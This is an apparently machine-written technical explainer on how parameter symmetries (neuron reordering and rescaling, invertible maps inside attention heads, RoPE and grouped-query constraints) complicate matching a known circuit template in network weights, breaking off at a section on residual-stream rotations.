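# Parameter symmetries as an obstacle to matching a known circuit in network weights

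## What it means to look for a known circuit in a network's weights

A neural network produces an output by combining an input with a long list of numbers, its weights, according to a fixed recipe. Training sets the weights, and nobody writes down the procedure they implement. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that procedure, and they usually explain it in terms of circuits. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network, consisting of a set of features (single neurons, or directions in the space that a layer's neurons span) and the weights that connect them.

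Much of the field starts from a network and tries to work out what its components do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) also describes the reverse approach, which starts from a proposed role and looks for the components that fill it. Looking for a known circuit in weights is a strict form of this. The searcher has a template, which is a small set of weights, or of relations between weights, known to implement a given algorithm. The searcher then inspects the weights of another network, the host, without running it, to decide whether it contains the template and, if so, which of its neurons or attention heads play which part.

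### Function, algorithm and weights

A function is a map from inputs to outputs. An algorithm is a series of steps that computes the function, and a weight realisation is one set of weights that carries out those steps. *Algorithms for Neural Networks* (Morrison, 2024) gives a small example of why the difference matters. A network that maps 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 4, 6, 8 and 10 might double the input and then add two, $2x+2$, or add one and then double, $2(x+1)$.

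Both fit in a network with a single hidden neuron, $y = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(ax+b)+d$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. The hidden neuron holds $2x$ when $(a,b,c,d)=(2,0,1,2)$ and $x+1$ when $(a,b,c,d)=(1,1,2,0)$. The two networks agree on every input from zero upwards but differ on negative inputs. At $x=-1$, for example, the first outputs 2 and the second outputs 0. A third network, $(10,0,0.2,2)$, holds $10x$ in its hidden neuron and gives the same output as $(2,0,1,2)$ on every input. Because it runs the same steps in different units, a search with $(2,0,1,2)$ as its template should accept it and reject $(1,1,2,0)$. But $(1,1,2,0)$ is closer to the template in plain distance between the weights, at about 2.6 compared with 8.0 for $(10,0,0.2,2)$.

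This verdict depends on what it means for a network to "implement" an algorithm, which is the question Morrison raises. The standard answer is that the network has parts corresponding to the algorithm's steps, so a network implementing $2(x+1)$ must have something inside it that corresponds to $x+1$. Morrison objects that researchers have found such parts only for a few tasks in a few networks. Inputs and outputs alone can't distinguish $2x+2$ from $2(x+1)$, so he proposes using learning speed. A network that implements $2x+2$ needs one adjustment to learn $4x+2$ and two to learn $4x+4$, while for a network that implements $2(x+1)$ the counts are reversed. He trained two small networks on data from $2x+2$, from different starting weights, and then retrained them on such variants. One was faster on the $4x+4$ kind and the other on the $4x+2$ kind. Morrison accepts that, under his proposal,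 which algorithm a network implements depends on its learning rule and its training data. Weights alone could then never determine the algorithm, so anyone who searches them for a template is already assuming the standard answer.

Causal abstraction is the formal version of that account. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) adopts a definition from earlier work in which an algorithm is an abstraction of a network if some map $\tau$ sends the network's hidden states to the values of the algorithm's variables, and interventions on the network correspond under $\tau$ to interventions on the algorithm. Forcing the hidden neuron to a new value must therefore have the same effect as changing the intermediate result. Whether an algorithm counts as an abstraction of a network depends on which maps are allowed. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding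 and Icard (2025) defend the account but warn that lax constraints on the map may let in too many claims about what a system represents. The experiments in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) support this concern by showing that several algorithms could be aligned with one network, and one algorithm with several of its subspaces.

Those alignments used activations, the values that neurons take while the network runs. A template allows fewer alignments because it also constrains the weights that lead from one state to the next. But a failed search is weak evidence by itself that the algorithm is absent, because the host may run the same algorithm in weights that the template does not cover.

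### Why read the weights

Behavioural evidence about a network comes from running it and observing what it does, so it is limited by the inputs someone chooses. Suppose a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) contains a mechanism that acts only on one particular sequence of three tokens. There are $1.25\times10^{14}$ such sequences, and a test set of a billion tokens covers fewer than one in 100,000 of them. The test set may never trigger the mechanism, even though the mechanism's weights are in the file.

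Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, make the same argument about attention heads in language models. A head can behave differently on different inputs, so any chosen set of inputs may miss some of its functions. A thorough test might need the whole training corpus, which takes a lot of compute to run and is often unavailable. The examples that activate a head can also mislead people who try to interpret them.

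Structural evidence is read from the weights without running the network, so it can't be biased by a test set. Mechanistic Validity's *Structural Evidence*, part of an online guide to testing claims about circuits, describes a different limitation, the gap between capacity and use. Weights may be able to perform a computation that no input ever triggers. Negative conclusions are more secure, because if a component's weights cannot perform a step, that component does not perform it, even if an experiment on activations seems to suggest that it does.

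### The parts of a transformer

The simplest host is a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with two layers of weights. Writing the input $x$ as a row vector,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\varphi(xW_{\text{in}}+b_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}+b_{\text{out}},$$

where $\varphi$ is a fixed nonlinear function such as ReLU, applied to each entry separately. Neuron $i$ owns column $i$ of $W_{\text{in}}$ (its incoming weights), entry $i$ of $b_{\text{in}}$, and row $i$ of $W_{\text{out}}$ (its outgoing weights).

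A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, combines such MLPs with attention heads. Both work on the residual stream, a vector of width $d$ at each token position, from which every layer reads and to which every layer adds. Stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$. A head has four weight matrices: $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, of size $d\times d_h$, and $W_O$, of size $d_h\times d$, with $d_h$ usually much smaller than $d$. Leaving out biases, it computes

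$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XW_QW_K^{\top}X^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right),\qquad \mathrm{head}(X)=A\,X\,W_VW_O .$$

Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one, and in language models a mask sets the weight of later positions to zero. The four matrices affect the head's output only through two products. The QK circuit, $W_{QK}=W_QW_K^{\top}$, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, $W_{OV}=W_VW_O$, determines what it copies from there.

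In most current designs a normalisation layer $N$ rescales the vector before each head or MLP reads it, so that one block of the transformer computes

$$X'=X+\sum_h A_h\,N(X)\,W_{OV}^{h},\qquad X''=X'+\mathrm{MLP}(N(X')),$$

with each $A_h$ likewise computed from $N(X)$. Two kinds of normalisation are common:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\bar{x}}{\sqrt{s^2+\epsilon}}+\beta,\qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_i x_i^2+\epsilon}} .$$

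Here $\bar{x}$ and $s^2$ are the mean and variance of the entries of $x$, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The embedding $E$ is a matrix with one row of length $d$ for each token in the vocabulary, and it supplies the first state of the stream. The unembedding $U$ turns the last state into a score for each possible next token.

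These parts are enough for a first search. Elhelo and Geva compute $M=E\,W_{OV}\,U$ for every head. The entry in row $s$ and column $t$ measures how strongly the head promotes token $t$ when it attends to token $s$. Their template is a list of word pairs $(s,t)$, such as countries and their capitals, and a head's score is the share of pairs for which the entry for $t$ is among the highest in row $s$. In Llama-3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, this score correlated at 0.85 with what the heads did on country-to-capital prompts. For the relation between a word and its last letter, the correlation was 0.67 on isolated words and 0.36 in context. A head's score can differ from what it does on a prompt because $M$ leaves out $W_{QK}$, which determines where the head attends.

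A template can also span several heads. An induction head continues a repeated pattern. After A B … A, it attends to the earlier B and copies it, relying on a head in an earlier layer that attends to the previous token. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) trained three small transformers on Python code, romanised Japanese and English, removed the embedding and unembedding, and gave the remaining seven million weights of each to the language model Claude Opus 5.5. Claude could compute on the arrays but not run the network. Working from QK and OV products, it listed the head that Kundu had identified by running the full network in all 15 runs. For two of the three networks, it also listed neighbouring heads that scored well below Kundu's threshold. It never found the Python network's strongest previous-token head, having concluded that such heads must be in the first layer.

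In the same 15 runs, the model answered "English" every time it was asked what language the network had learned from. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a cruder failure in the same model, working without tools on small image classifiers. He scrambled the values inside every weight array of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The network's accuracy fell from 82% to 8%, but the model still gave CIFAR-10 as its best guess, though its stated confidence dropped from 90% to 45%. Most of these image-classifier results come from single runs. A judgment about weights is evidence only if different weights would have changed it, and a template helps because it specifies beforehand what the weights must look like. *Weight Oracles* (2026), which trains language models to read weights, treats it as unverified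 whether structure found in small networks stays recoverable in large language models.

### The hand-built curve detectors

The best-known attempt to write a template by hand concerns InceptionV1, an image classifier that contributors to the online journal Distill studied neuron by neuron. One of its early layers, 3b, contains ten neurons that respond to curved lines and edges, each preferring a different orientation. *Curve Detectors* measured how strongly each neuron fired in response to artificial curves of varying orientation and radius. The most effective curves produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for real images.

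Olah and colleagues then looked at how the network builds these neurons. A 5×5 grid of weights connects an early curve detector in the previous layer to a full curve detector of the same orientation. The positive weights lie along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them, so the later neuron adds up small pieces of curve that run tangent to the large one. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights in the same places. For full curve detectors of other orientations, the whole pattern rotates to match. The grids come from multiplying two successive convolutions, which ignores one ReLU between them. Interpreting these weights required first knowing what the neurons at both ends respond to, and that knowledge came largely from running the network.

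The researchers then rebuilt the circuit by hand, setting its weights from their understanding of the algorithm, in which edge filters feed line detectors, and lines and early curves feed the full curve detectors. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020), the slides of a talk, describes this "clean-room" copy, which has hundreds of neurons over five layers and a small Python program that filled in the weights. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh et al., 2021) compares the hand-built network with InceptionV1 on the same synthetic curves, and reports that the hand-built neurons approximate InceptionV1's across a range of radii and orientations.

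That comparison used activations. Nobody compared the weights directly, and it is hard to see how anyone could have. The Python program orders and scales its neurons in its own way, so row 17 of one matrix need not correspond to the same feature as row 17 of the other. The result is good evidence that the hand-written algorithm detects curves much as InceptionV1 does. It is weaker evidence that the two work alike internally, because a curve detector built differently but with the same responses would also have passed. The case for internal similarity rests on the reading of the weight grids. Olah and colleagues also concede that their arguments do not fully rule out some other, rare stimulus that makes the curve neurons fire.

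Olah and colleagues set a higher standard for claiming that two networks share a circuit, which requires finding matching features over several layers of several models, then showing that the same weight structure connects them in each. In 2020 they had only anecdotal evidence, such as curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network. The list of features was also incomplete. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as combinations of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Gorton found further curve detectors that no single neuron represents, so a search that compared neurons one by one would have missed them.

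### The obstacle

Many weight settings compute the same function, because reordering or rescaling neurons, or rotating a transformer's internal coordinates, can leave the output unchanged. A template circuit and a copy that computes exactly the same function inside a host network can therefore differ in nearly every weight.

Researchers can deal with parameter symmetries in three ways. They can compare invariants, which are quantities that stay the same across equivalent weights. They can put both networks into a canonical form, which is one agreed way of writing each set of equivalent weights. Or they can use weight matching, which searches for the reordering, rescaling or rotation that brings one network closest to the other. If weight matching tries enough alignments, it will find some good fits by chance.

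## How neurons and attention heads can be rewritten without changing the function

Multiplying the hidden neuron's incoming weight by five and dividing its outgoing weight by five turns the network $(2,0,1,2)$ into its equivalent $(10,0,0.2,2)$. This transformation is a parameter symmetry. A network's symmetries depend mostly on where its nonlinear functions are.

### Symmetry, group and orbit

Write $\theta$ for all the weights of a network and $f(\theta,x)$ for its output on input $x$. A parameter symmetry $g$ turns $\theta$ into other weights, $g\cdot\theta$, such that

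$$f(g\cdot\theta,\,x)=f(\theta,\,x)\qquad\text{for every }\theta\text{ and every }x.$$

The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) also lists weaker symmetries, which preserve only the training loss or the output on particular data. The difference matters for structural evidence. For example, $(2,0,1,2)$ and $(1,1,2,0)$ give the same output on all inputs from zero upwards, but no parameter symmetry in the strict sense connects them.

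A set of such changes forms a group if it contains the change that does nothing, an inverse for every change, and the combined effect of any two changes made one after the other. The orbit of $\theta$ under a group $G$ is everything the group can reach from it:

$$\mathcal{O}(\theta)=\{\,g\cdot\theta : g\in G\,\}.$$

Every change has an inverse, so two orbits are either identical or disjoint. Searching for an exact copy of a template therefore means checking whether some part of the host lies on the template's orbit.

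### Reordering neurons

Take the two-layer MLP with incoming weights $W_{\text{in}}$ and outgoing weights $W_{\text{out}}$, and let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by $P$ on the right reorders columns, and $PP^{\top}=I$. Replace $W_{\text{in}}$ by $W_{\text{in}}P$, $b_{\text{in}}$ by $b_{\text{in}}P$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ by $P^{\top}W_{\text{out}}$. Apart from the output bias, which stays as it was, the new output is

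$$\begin{aligned}
\varphi(xW_{\text{in}}P+b_{\text{in}}P)\,P^{\top}W_{\text{out}}
&=\varphi\big((xW_{\text{in}}+b_{\text{in}})P\big)\,P^{\top}W_{\text{out}}\\
&=\varphi(xW_{\text{in}}+b_{\text{in}})\,PP^{\top}W_{\text{out}}\\
&=\varphi(xW_{\text{in}}+b_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}} .
\end{aligned}$$

Only the second line depends on the nonlinearity. It holds because $\varphi$ applies the same function to each entry separately, so reordering the entries before or after applying $\varphi$ gives the same result.

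A layer of $h$ neurons has $h!$ orderings, and the counts for successive layers multiply. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) put the total at about $10^{3498}$ for an MLP with three layers of width 512, though the exact value of $(512!)^3$ is nearer $4\times10^{3499}$. They give $10^{35160}$ for the image classifier VGG16 and $10^{55109}$ for ResNet50, compared with at most about $10^{82}$ atoms in the observable universe. They note that only the random seed determines which of these orderings a training run ends in.

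### Rescaling neurons and flipping their signs

Without the nonlinearity, far more than reordering would be possible. Any invertible matrix $g$ could go between the layers, since $(W_{\text{in}}\,g)(g^{-1}W_{\text{out}})=W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}}$. The invertible $n\times n$ matrices form a group called $\mathrm{GL}(n)$, so a purely linear network with $h$ hidden neurons has a $\mathrm{GL}(h)$ symmetry. The function $\varphi$ removes most of it. What remains, besides reordering, comes from a test that follows from a general proposition in the survey by Zhao and colleagues. If there are numbers $\lambda$ and $\mu$, neither of them zero, with

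$$\varphi(\lambda z)=\mu\,\varphi(z)\qquad\text{for every }z,$$

then multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by $\lambda$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $\mu$ leaves the output unchanged.

ReLU passes the test for every positive $\lambda$, with $\mu=\lambda$, because $\max(0,\lambda z)=\lambda\max(0,z)$. A layer of 512 hidden neurons therefore has 512 free scales, one per neuron. Negative factors fail because ReLU is zero for negative inputs but not for positive ones. Squared ReLU also passes for positive $\lambda$, with $\mu=\lambda^2$, so its outgoing weights are divided by $\lambda^2$.

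The function tanh levels off at $-1$ and $1$, so multiplying its input by a positive factor other than 1 does not multiply its output by a constant. But $\tanh(-z)=-\tanh(z)$, which gives $\lambda=\mu=-1$. Flipping the sign of all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. Together with reordering the neurons, these sign flips give a layer of $h$ tanh neurons $2^h\,h!$ equivalent versions.

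GELU, common in language models, is $\mathrm{GELU}(z)=z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. It passes the test only if the ratio $\Phi(\lambda z)/\Phi(z)$ is the same at every nonzero $z$. The ratio approaches 1 near $z=0$, so it would have to be 1 everywhere, which happens only for $\lambda=1$. GELU neurons therefore have neither a free scale nor a free sign. In practice, however, a neuron whose inputs are usually large can change scale with little effect on the output, because GELU is almost the same as ReLU far from zero. For example, $\mathrm{GELU}(8)$ and $2\,\mathrm{GELU}(4)$ agree to within 0.01%, while closer to zero, $\mathrm{GELU}(2)$ exceeds $2\,\mathrm{GELU}(1)$ by 16%.

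Many current language models use a gated layer called SwiGLU instead, which computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\big[\mathrm{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}})\odot(xW_{\text{up}})\big]\,W_{\text{down}},\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Each neuron has a column in $W_{\text{gate}}$, a column in $W_{\text{up}}$ and a row in $W_{\text{down}}$, and reordering the neurons has to move all three together. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026), a paper on optimisers that take symmetries into account, shows that the "up" and "down" weights can be rescaled against each other, like the two layers of a ReLU network, but the gate weights cannot be rescaled this way. The paper considers only positive factors, but the "up" branch passes through no nonlinearity, so any nonzero factor works, including negative ones. Because the gate column's scale and sign are fixed, a search can compare the gate columns of two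 networks directly if both express the residual stream in the same coordinates, and it only has to find the order of the neurons.

Neurons in such a layer cannot be mixed without changing the function. *Gauge Quant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) gives two reasons why a rotation $R$ of the hidden layer cannot be absorbed into the weights before it. SiLU acts entry by entry, so in general $\mathrm{SiLU}(vR)\neq\mathrm{SiLU}(v)R$. Entrywise products also fail to commute with the rotation, since in general $(aR)\odot(bR)\neq(a\odot b)R$.

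### A worked example: XOR

XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. A network with two ReLU neurons computes it:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1).$$

For the inputs $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ this gives 0, 1, 1 and $2-2=0$. Take this network as the template. In matrix form,

$$W_{\text{in}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad b_{\text{in}}=(0,\,-1),\quad W_{\text{out}}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

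Now swap the two neurons, then multiply the incoming weights of the new first neuron by 0.5 and those of the new second neuron by 4, and divide their outgoing weights by the same factors. The result is a host that computes the same function on every pair of real numbers:

$$y=-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5x_1+0.5x_2-0.5)+0.25\,\mathrm{ReLU}(4x_1+4x_2).$$

Written out neuron by neuron, with each neuron's two incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight in that order, the template is $(1,1,0,1,\;1,1,-1,-2)$ and the host is $(0.5,0.5,-0.5,-4,\;4,4,0,0.25)$. Cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the two lengths, is a common way to compare such lists. It equals 1 for lists that point the same way. For these two it is

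$$\frac{4.5}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{48.81}}\approx0.20 .$$

Undoing the swap alone raises the similarity to 0.80. Undoing the rescaling alone lowers it to exactly 0, even though this removes one of the two differences between the host and the template. Undoing both brings it to 1. Other points on the same orbit can have an even lower similarity. If the factors after the swap are 0.04 and 0.01 instead of 0.5 and 4, it is $-0.71$. A low or even negative similarity between raw weights is therefore not evidence that a circuit is absent.

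### The freedom inside an attention head

An attention head has no nonlinearity between its query and key matrices, or between its value and output matrices, so the whole group of invertible matrices survives there. Let $M$ and $N$ be any invertible $d_h\times d_h$ matrices, and write $M^{-\top}$ for the transpose of the inverse of $M$. Then

$$(W_QM)(W_KM^{-\top})^{\top}=W_Q\,MM^{-1}\,W_K^{\top}=W_{QK},\qquad (W_VN)(N^{-1}W_O)=W_{OV}.$$

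A head's weights can be rewritten without changing where the head attends or what information it copies. Column 17 of $W_Q$ can become any mixture of the head's query columns, so comparing it with column 17 of another head's query matrix is pointless. The order of the heads can also change, because the layer adds up their outputs.

In models with biases, some of these can also be changed without changing the function. A bias on the keys adds the same amount to every score in a row of the attention matrix. Softmax depends only on differences within a row, so this bias can take any value without affecting the output. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, points out such irrelevant bias terms. A bias on the values shifts the output by a constant, because each row of attention weights sums to one, and the output bias can absorb any part of that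 constant.

Papers differ on the size of the query–key freedom. François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, allow only orthogonal matrices (rotations and reflections). They apply the same matrix to queries and keys, which preserves dot products only if the matrix is orthogonal. Applying its inverse transpose to the keys instead preserves dot products for any invertible matrix. For a head of width 64, the orthogonal matrices have 2,016 free dimensions and the invertible matrices have 4,096, so allowing only orthogonal matrices misses about half of the freedom.

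Morrow works out how many of the weights these freedoms make redundant. In a head with $d_h$ columns reading a stream of width $d$, the query and key matrices hold $2d\,d_h$ numbers, of which $d_h^2$ are redundant. With $d_h=d/H$ for $H$ heads, the redundant share is $1/(2H)$, and it is the same for the value and output matrices. Splitting attention into more heads therefore leaves fewer parameters redundant. *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* counts over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a transformer of 110 million parameters. Twelve layers with twelve heads of width 64 would account for that figure, since $12\times12\times2\times64^2=1{,}179{,}648$. These dimensions are about 1% of the model's total, but moving along them can change every entry of every attention matrix.

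Weights on the same orbit produce the same output, but training does not treat them alike. In *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) prove that idealised gradient descent, with infinitely small steps, keeps every entry of $W_Q^{\top}W_Q-W_K^{\top}W_K$ at its starting value, so the finished head still depends on its random starting weights. Real training follows this rule only roughly. Nguyen and Montúfar saw the quantities drift in some parts of a language model over a long run, and in Morrow's small experiments some of the optimiser's updates moved weights along directions that do not affect the output. Weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights, also distinguishes between some weights on the same orbit. Bento and Seabra note that rotating a head's coordinates leaves this sum unchanged, while other invertible changes alter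 it. Weight decay may therefore narrow down how a head's coordinates are stretched, but not how they are rotated.

Rounding breaks the equivalence too. Bento and Seabra fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a small language model, while learning rotations of the value coordinates of its heads and of its MLP activations. At 16-bit precision, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 9.56 with or without the rotations. After they rounded the weights to 4 bits, it was 16.76 with the rotations and 27.69 without. They measured this on a single stretch of 2,048 tokens, so the exact values mean little. But a gap is expected, because rounding acts on each coordinate separately and leaves a host stored in 4 bits only near the orbit of its original.

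### What rotary embeddings and grouped queries remove

The derivation for $W_{QK}$ assumed that nothing stands between queries and keys. Most current models put something there. Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) tell the model about word order by rotating each query and key before it compares them. The method divides a head's $d_h$ coordinates into $d_h/2$ planes and, at position $n$, turns plane $j$ by the angle $n\theta_j$, with a different frequency $\theta_j$ for each plane. The score between a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ then depends on a rotation matrix $R_{m-n}$:

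$$x_m\,W_Q\,R_{m-n}\,W_K^{\top}\,x_n^{\top}.$$

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives what remains of the freedom. Suppose that $W_Q$ becomes $W_QM$ and $W_K$ becomes $W_KM'$. Every score stays the same only if

$$M\,R_{\tau}\,M'^{\top}=R_{\tau}\qquad\text{for every distance }\tau .$$

At $\tau=0$ there is no rotation, so $M'=M^{-\top}$ as before. Putting this back in gives $MR_{\tau}=R_{\tau}M$, so $M$ has to commute with all the rotations. If each plane is read as a complex number, $R_{\tau}$ multiplies the $j$-th one by $e^{i\tau\theta_j}$. With all frequencies different, the only matrices that commute with every such multiplication are those that multiply each plane by a complex number of its own. In real coordinates $M$ consists of $2\times2$ blocks

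$$\begin{pmatrix}a_j&-b_j\\ b_j&a_j\end{pmatrix},\qquad (a_j,b_j)\neq(0,0),$$

each of which turns its plane by some angle and stretches it by some factor. The keys turn by the same angle and shrink by the same factor.

Rotary encoding reduces the query–key freedom of a head of width 128 from 16,384 dimensions to 128. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) find the same group in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*. Bento and Seabra report a smaller group, with 64 dimensions at this width, because they consider only rotations, not stretching. If two planes shared a frequency, $M$ could also mix them. Coordinates that an architecture leaves unrotated keep their full freedom. Older position encodings that are added to the input, such as sinusoidal ones, do not reduce the query–key freedom, and neither kind of encoding restricts the value–output freedom.

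Each plane has its own frequency, which helps when matching the planes of two heads. Plane 5 of the template can correspond only to the plane with the same frequency in the host, so only one angle and one scale per plane remain to be found.

Grouped-query attention ties heads together. To save memory, several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. If $M$ changes the shared keys, every query head in the group has to make up for the same change, so the group has one $M$ and one $N$ where separate heads would each have their own. Nguyen and Montúfar write this out for a group $j$ with query heads $i=1,\dots,k$. In the notation used above, it is

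$$W_Q^{ij}\to W_Q^{ij}M_j,\quad W_K^{j}\to W_K^{j}M_j^{-\top},\quad W_V^{j}\to W_V^{j}N_j,\quad W_O^{ij}\to N_j^{-1}W_O^{ij}.$$

Grouping also restricts how heads can change places. Individual query heads can swap only within their group, though whole groups can swap with each other. Llama-3.1 8B, the model in which Elhelo and Geva looked for word relations, has 32 query heads of width 128 in each layer, in eight groups of four. The table shows the freedom in one such attention layer and in three variants.

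| Design of the layer | Free dimensions, queries and keys | Free dimensions, values and outputs | Orderings of the heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values, no RoPE | 524,288 | 524,288 | $32!\approx2.6\times10^{35}$ |
| Separate keys and values, RoPE | 4,096 | 524,288 | $32!\approx2.6\times10^{35}$ |
| Eight groups, no RoPE | 131,072 | 131,072 | $8!\,(4!)^8\approx4.4\times10^{15}$ |
| Eight groups, RoPE (Llama-3.1 8B) | 1,024 | 131,072 | $8!\,(4!)^8\approx4.4\times10^{15}$ |

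Almost all the remaining continuous freedom is in the value and output weights, so where a head attends is now much easier to compare between networks than what it copies.

### Whether the list is complete

Each of these changes preserves the function, but a searcher also needs any two weight settings with the same function to lie on one orbit. Zhao and colleagues call a symmetry group complete if it meets this condition. Without completeness, a search that covered the template's whole orbit could still miss an exact functional copy.

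For any group of the kind described so far, some networks allow other weight changes that also preserve the function. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can be anything. If two neurons have identical incoming weights and biases, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so that sum can be split between them in any way. Completeness theorems therefore exclude such cases by assumption.

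The question of which weight changes preserve a tanh network's function was settled in the early 1990s. Hecht-Nielsen described the permutation symmetries in 1990, and in 1993 Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen studied the group generated by reorderings and sign flips. In the notes *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), Shalizi finds their theory of that group fairly complete but observes that it leaves a narrow possibility of continuous symmetries, about which they say little. Zhao and colleagues report that Sussmann in 1992 and Fefferman and Markel in 1993 proved the converse: under known conditions, two tanh networks with the same function have the same architecture and differ only by reordering and sign flips. Kůrková and Kainen extended such results in 1994 to activation functions that level off at both ends. Their theorem does not apply to GELU, which keeps growing. A related theorem of Albertini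 and Sontag does not apply either, because it requires the activation function's second derivative to be zero at the origin, and GELU's is about 0.8 there.

For the XOR template, completeness is easy to check by hand. The output depends only on $s=x_1+x_2$. It is flat for $s<0$, rises with slope 1 up to $s=1$, and falls with slope $-1$ after that. Each ReLU neuron bends the output along a single line, so a two-neuron network needs one neuron for the bend at $s=0$ and the other for the bend at $s=1$. The sizes of the bends fix each neuron's incoming weights times its outgoing weight, up to sign. That leaves only the side on which each neuron is active. A neuron active to the left of $s=0$ would add a slope of $-1$ there if it made the first bend, and $+2$ if it made the second. The output is flat there, but neither slope is zero and they don't sum to zero, so both neurons must be active on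 the right. Every two-neuron ReLU network that computes the template's function on all real inputs is therefore a reordered and rescaled copy of the template.

ReLU networks in general are less tidy. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof by Petzka and others that two-layer ReLU networks have no symmetries beyond reordering and positive rescaling, except in a degenerate case where two neurons switch on along the same boundary. In that wording the exception is too narrow, as this identity shows:

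$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-z_1-z_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(-z_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-z_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1+z_2).$$

Three ReLU neurons whose inputs satisfy $z_1+z_2+z_3=0$ can flip sign together without changing their sum: $\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(z_i)=\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(-z_i)$. This holds because $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=z$, and the three linear terms add up to zero. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are different directions in the input, the three boundaries on each side are distinct, and no reordering or positive rescaling turns one side into the other. GELU and SiLU also satisfy $f(z)-f(-z)=z$, so neurons that cannot be flipped individually can still be flipped as a group. This requires an exact cancellation between weights, which randomly drawn weights almost never have, but templates written by hand, with entries such as 1 and $-2$, may well have it.

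Deeper ReLU networks can have further hidden symmetries, for example when a neuron never becomes active on any value that the layers below can produce. In experiments by Grigsby and others, summarised by Zhao and colleagues, networks were more likely to be free of hidden symmetries when their inputs and layers were wide, and less likely when they were deep. Existing proofs for deep ReLU networks cover only certain shapes, and they rule out other symmetries only for a set of weights of nonzero volume, not for almost all weights.

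*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo et al., 2024) proves that two multi-head attention layers compute the same function exactly when they differ by a reordering of heads and invertible matrices inside each head. The proof uses a theorem that heads with different QK circuits cannot cancel one another out. If two layers compute the same function, subtracting one from the other gives a layer with twice as many heads that outputs zero on every input. Each head of the first layer must therefore have the same QK and OV circuits as a head of the second. Any two ways of writing a matrix of rank $d_h$ as a product of factors of width $d_h$ differ only by an invertible matrix, so the weights of the matched heads do too.

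The theorem requires every QK and OV circuit to have the full rank that the head's width allows, and no two heads in a layer to have the same QK circuit. Tran, Vo and colleagues argue that these conditions hold in practice because training starts from random weights. This is a fair assumption for a host, although training could later bring two heads close together. It is a poor assumption for a template, because a hand-written head that compares a single feature uses one column of $W_Q$ and may leave the other 63 at zero. When a query column is zero, the corresponding key column can hold any values without changing the function, so weights that compute the same function can lie in different orbits.

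Later papers extend the theorem to newer designs. Tran, Bui and colleagues show that with RoPE the reduced group is again complete under similar conditions. Nguyen and Montúfar cover grouped-query attention without RoPE. Their result describes all equivalent weights near a typical setting, but not distant ones such as reordered heads. Neither theorem covers the combination of RoPE and grouped queries used in Llama-3.1 8B.

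These results each concern a single attention layer. For a transformer block with an MLP, Tran, Vo and colleagues list changes that preserve the function but do not prove that there are no others. According to Zhao and colleagues, Henry and others found every symmetry of a stack of attention layers without softmax, including one that links the value matrix of one layer to the query and key matrices of the next. *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* describes the symmetry group of a full model as the product of the groups of its layers. That product contains only changes made within single layers, so it omits rotations of the residual stream, which simultaneously change every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream.

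## Why the residual stream's coordinates differ between transformers

A transformer's output depends on its residual stream only through the matrices that read from it. A residual-stream rotation applies the same rotation to the output of every matrix that writes to the stream and undoes it in every matrix that reads from the stream. The network then computes the same function in different coordinates.

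### Rotating every matrix at once

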